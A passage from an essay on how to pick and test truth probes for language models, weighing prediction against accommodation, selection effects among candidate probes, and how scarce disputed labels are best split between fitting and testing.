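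Worrall's account applies to probes almost unchanged, with a probe's weights as the free parameters. Mayo's idea of a severe test also applies, and it leads to a similar conclusion to the likelihood ratios. If probe B were the truth-tracking probe, A would get 8 or more of the 10 disputed statements right only about 0.16 per cent of the time. If A were merely guessing, it would do so about 5.5 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that A is better than B has therefore passed a severe test, and a more severe one than the hypothesis that A is better than guessing.

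Two probes on the same layer that fit the labels equally well get the same Akaike score. Hitchcock and Sober's warning about overfitting applies to the refitted probe B, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem with the original probe B.

Maher's and White's arguments apply to the procedure that produced a probe, so a probe's success also supports other probes made in the same way. Suppose that a good procedure produces a truth-tracking probe 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, and that the researchers initially think their procedure is equally likely to be good or bad. At that point, a probe from their procedure has a 45 per cent chance of tracking the truth. If probe A turns out to track the truth, the odds that the procedure is good rise to 8 to 1, and the next probe's chance rises to 72 per cent.

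If the same procedure also produced probe B, and B turns out not to track the truth, the odds fall to (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.8 to 1. The chance that the next probe tracks the truth is then only about 55 per cent. So to know how far to trust a procedure, researchers have to count its failures, including the probes they threw away.

Lipton's argument about fudging applies to the researcher, whose choices of layer, prompt and statements can favour the probe she prefers even if every label in the data is correct.

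Keynes's argument applies to her too, if she has a reason to expect one probe to be better, such as the rule that Mallen and colleagues used for choosing a layer. If the reason makes A three times as probable as B, it is worth slightly more than one success on a disputed statement, since 3 is a little more than 7/3. (Barnes's argument applies as well if she announces the reason before the results come in.)

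These arguments are all forms of weak predictivism. In each, old facts would count as much as new ones if someone could guarantee that nobody had used them.

### Choosing a probe uses the facts up

A fact that helps to select a probe is no longer an independent test of it. Suppose a researcher has eight probes from different layers, and all of them merely guess on ten disputed statements. The chance that a given probe gets at least eight right is

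(45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 ≈ 0.055

since there are 45 ways to get exactly eight right, ten ways to get nine and one way to get ten. If the probes guess independently, the chance that at least one of them does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.055)⁸ ≈ 0.36

So about 36 per cent of the time she will have a probe with an impressive record, even though none of the eight is any good. Probes from neighbouring layers usually give similar labels, so the real figure is lower, though it can't fall below the 5.5 per cent for a single probe. The problem remains with only two candidates. If probes A and B are both guessing, one of them will get at least eight of ten disputed statements right about 11 per cent of the time.

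She can test the winner on ten more disputed statements. If it was guessing, it has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting eight or more right. If all eight probes were guessing, the chance that the winner passes both tests is 0.36 × 0.055, or about 2 per cent.

A Bayesian would account for the search through the prior probabilities. Suppose the researcher initially gave a one in ten chance that at least one of the eight probes tracked the truth. Each probe then had a chance of about 1 per cent, and a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the best-scoring probe's chance to only about 6 per cent. Reporting that probe's score without mentioning the other seven would be a mistake, because readers would probably start from a much higher prior.

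Real experiments can involve far more candidates. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and Li and colleagues ranked them by the accuracy of their probes on the held-back pairs. With over 1,100 pairs, the best probe would have scored only about 55 per cent if all of them had been guessing. The top probe scored 83.3 per cent, which luck can't explain, although that figure probably slightly overstates its accuracy. With ten statements, the same search couldn't rule out luck, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,024 independent guessing probes gets all ten right.

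Selection sometimes happens before the main comparison. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of finding truth without labels for the task at hand. Its probes used the layer at which CCS had performed best on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Measuring that performance requires knowing which solutions are correct, so labels affected even the probes fitted without them. The effect is small, since the labels only helped select one layer out of a few dozen, but GSM8K is not entirely new data for those probes.

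Waiting has a practical advantage because new events keep providing new batches of facts. Researchers can get fresh batches from old facts only if they divide those facts into batches at the start and don't use the later ones until they need them.

### Labels for fitting or labels for testing

If each label can be used only once, researchers have to decide whether to use it to fit a probe or to test one. One commenter on Burns's plan suggested that labels could only help a method find the truth, so there was no reason not to fit with them. But the commenter added that if a method needed the labels to do well, researchers should probably assume it was overfitting. The commenter wasn't sure whether it was better to fit a probe for consistency and test it with labels, or to fit it with labels and test it for consistency.

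Burns replied that he thought people would learn little if a probe fitted to labels also turned out to be consistent in ways they could check. He is clearly right about probes A and B. Probe B labels it true that Halmouth is larger than Dunwell and false that it isn't, so it is just as consistent as probe A. Farquhar and colleagues made the same point in general by proving that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss.

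The commenter's warning about overfitting seems too strong. The best probe fitted to Alice's labelled questions beat CCS on Bob's hard questions. Researchers can check for overfitting with held-out statements instead of assuming it.

Canavan and colleagues also combined both kinds of information by fitting a single probe both to labels for simple number comparisons and to the CCS loss on the harder task. They tested this and other methods in three difficult situations: when some feature other than truth was prominent, when nearly all the examples had the same label, and when some questions had no correct answer. The combined method sometimes did better than the alternatives, but no method was reliable in all three situations.

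Two results are especially relevant to probe B. Most methods sorted a collection of political claims by political leaning, although the prompt asked whether they were true. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with questions of political values, the methods were often at least as confident about the values as about the mathematics. Burns had hoped to recognise the human viewpoint by its uncertainty about questions people can't answer. These methods were confident about questions that have no single right answer, so uncertainty looks like a less dependable sign of the human viewpoint.

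A third option is to let the model supply the labels. In 2025 Anthropic described a method that trains a language model only on labels it produced itself. A chat assistant trained this way did better than a similar one trained with human supervision. A comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a post about the method, describes trying a similar idea with truth probes by searching for a consistent set of labels that a probe can predict in cross-validation. On most of the collections, the resulting probes did about as well as probes fitted to the true labels, although each was fitted using only 100 unlabelled statements.

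This is an ingenious use of prediction, but the predicted labels are the program's own. What most people would say about one town predicts well what they would say about another, so probe B's labels could pass the same test. Canavan and colleagues observed something like this with a method that needs less compute and also feeds a model's own labels back to it. On the questions about political values, the method ended up labelling every liberal answer correct, so the labels were very consistent with one another but had nothing to do with correctness.

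Labels for disputed statements are therefore the scarce ones. A researcher with thousands of ordinary labelled statements can use most of them for fitting, since they don't distinguish A from B. If she also has 60 labels for statements on which truth and popular opinion differ, fitting a probe to some of them would probably improve it. But she should keep at least 15 or 20 for the final choice, because she needs roughly that many for a ratio of 161. If she uses all 60 for fitting, she may get a better probe, but she will have none left to test whether it is better.

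Canavan and colleagues warn that methods for finding truth without labels are most useful where labels are unavailable, which is also where nobody would notice if the methods failed. New facts can reduce this danger for statements about the near future, because labels for those statements eventually become available.

### What no outcome can settle

A probe can correctly report what the model's information supports even when that information is wrong. If a flood drives thousands of people out of Dunwell a month before the census, the census will show that Halmouth is larger, and probe A will lose a point for doing what it should. The post *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* raises this problem for CCS, arguing that accuracy measures how well a method finds a model's beliefs only if those beliefs are all true.

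If probe A had a success rate of 0.7, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that it got five or fewer of ten disputed statements right. Testing more statements makes this less likely, but only if the model's information is right more often than popular opinion. On subjects where popular opinion is more accurate, the test would favour probe B, however faithfully probe A followed the model.

Whether that matters depends on what the researchers want. They should use whichever probe predicts best if they want to know which town will be larger, but to tell whether a model is lying, they need a probe that follows the model's beliefs, including the false ones. A probe that combined those beliefs with clues in the wording might predict the census better than probe A and still be worse at detecting lies.

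Sometimes two probes agree on every outcome that people can check. For example, a probe C might follow what people will conclude once they have seen the official results. As long as those results are accurate, probes A and C give the same labels to every statement that anyone can look up, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the researchers wait.

Probes A and C would differ if the census office regularly missed students and the model's information showed that it did. Dunwell might then be larger than Halmouth even though the published figures put Halmouth ahead. Anyone scoring the probes by those figures would count C as right and A as wrong, so new facts would favour the wrong probe. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods that use no labels will still have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. Methods that use labels also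 have this problem if the people supplying the labels can make the same mistake every time.

There may also be no probe A to find. Burns estimated a chance of about 75 to 80 per cent that future models will represent the truth of statements beyond human knowledge in a simple way. Much of that estimate came from the possibility that researchers could prompt or train a model to do so. The commenter also thought this was more likely than not, but thought the central question was whether a direction that reports the truth is simpler than one that gives whatever answer the training rewarded. If the two directions give the same answers wherever anyone can check, waiting for more facts won't reveal which of them a probe has found. Researchers would have to study how the model computes the activations that the probe reads.
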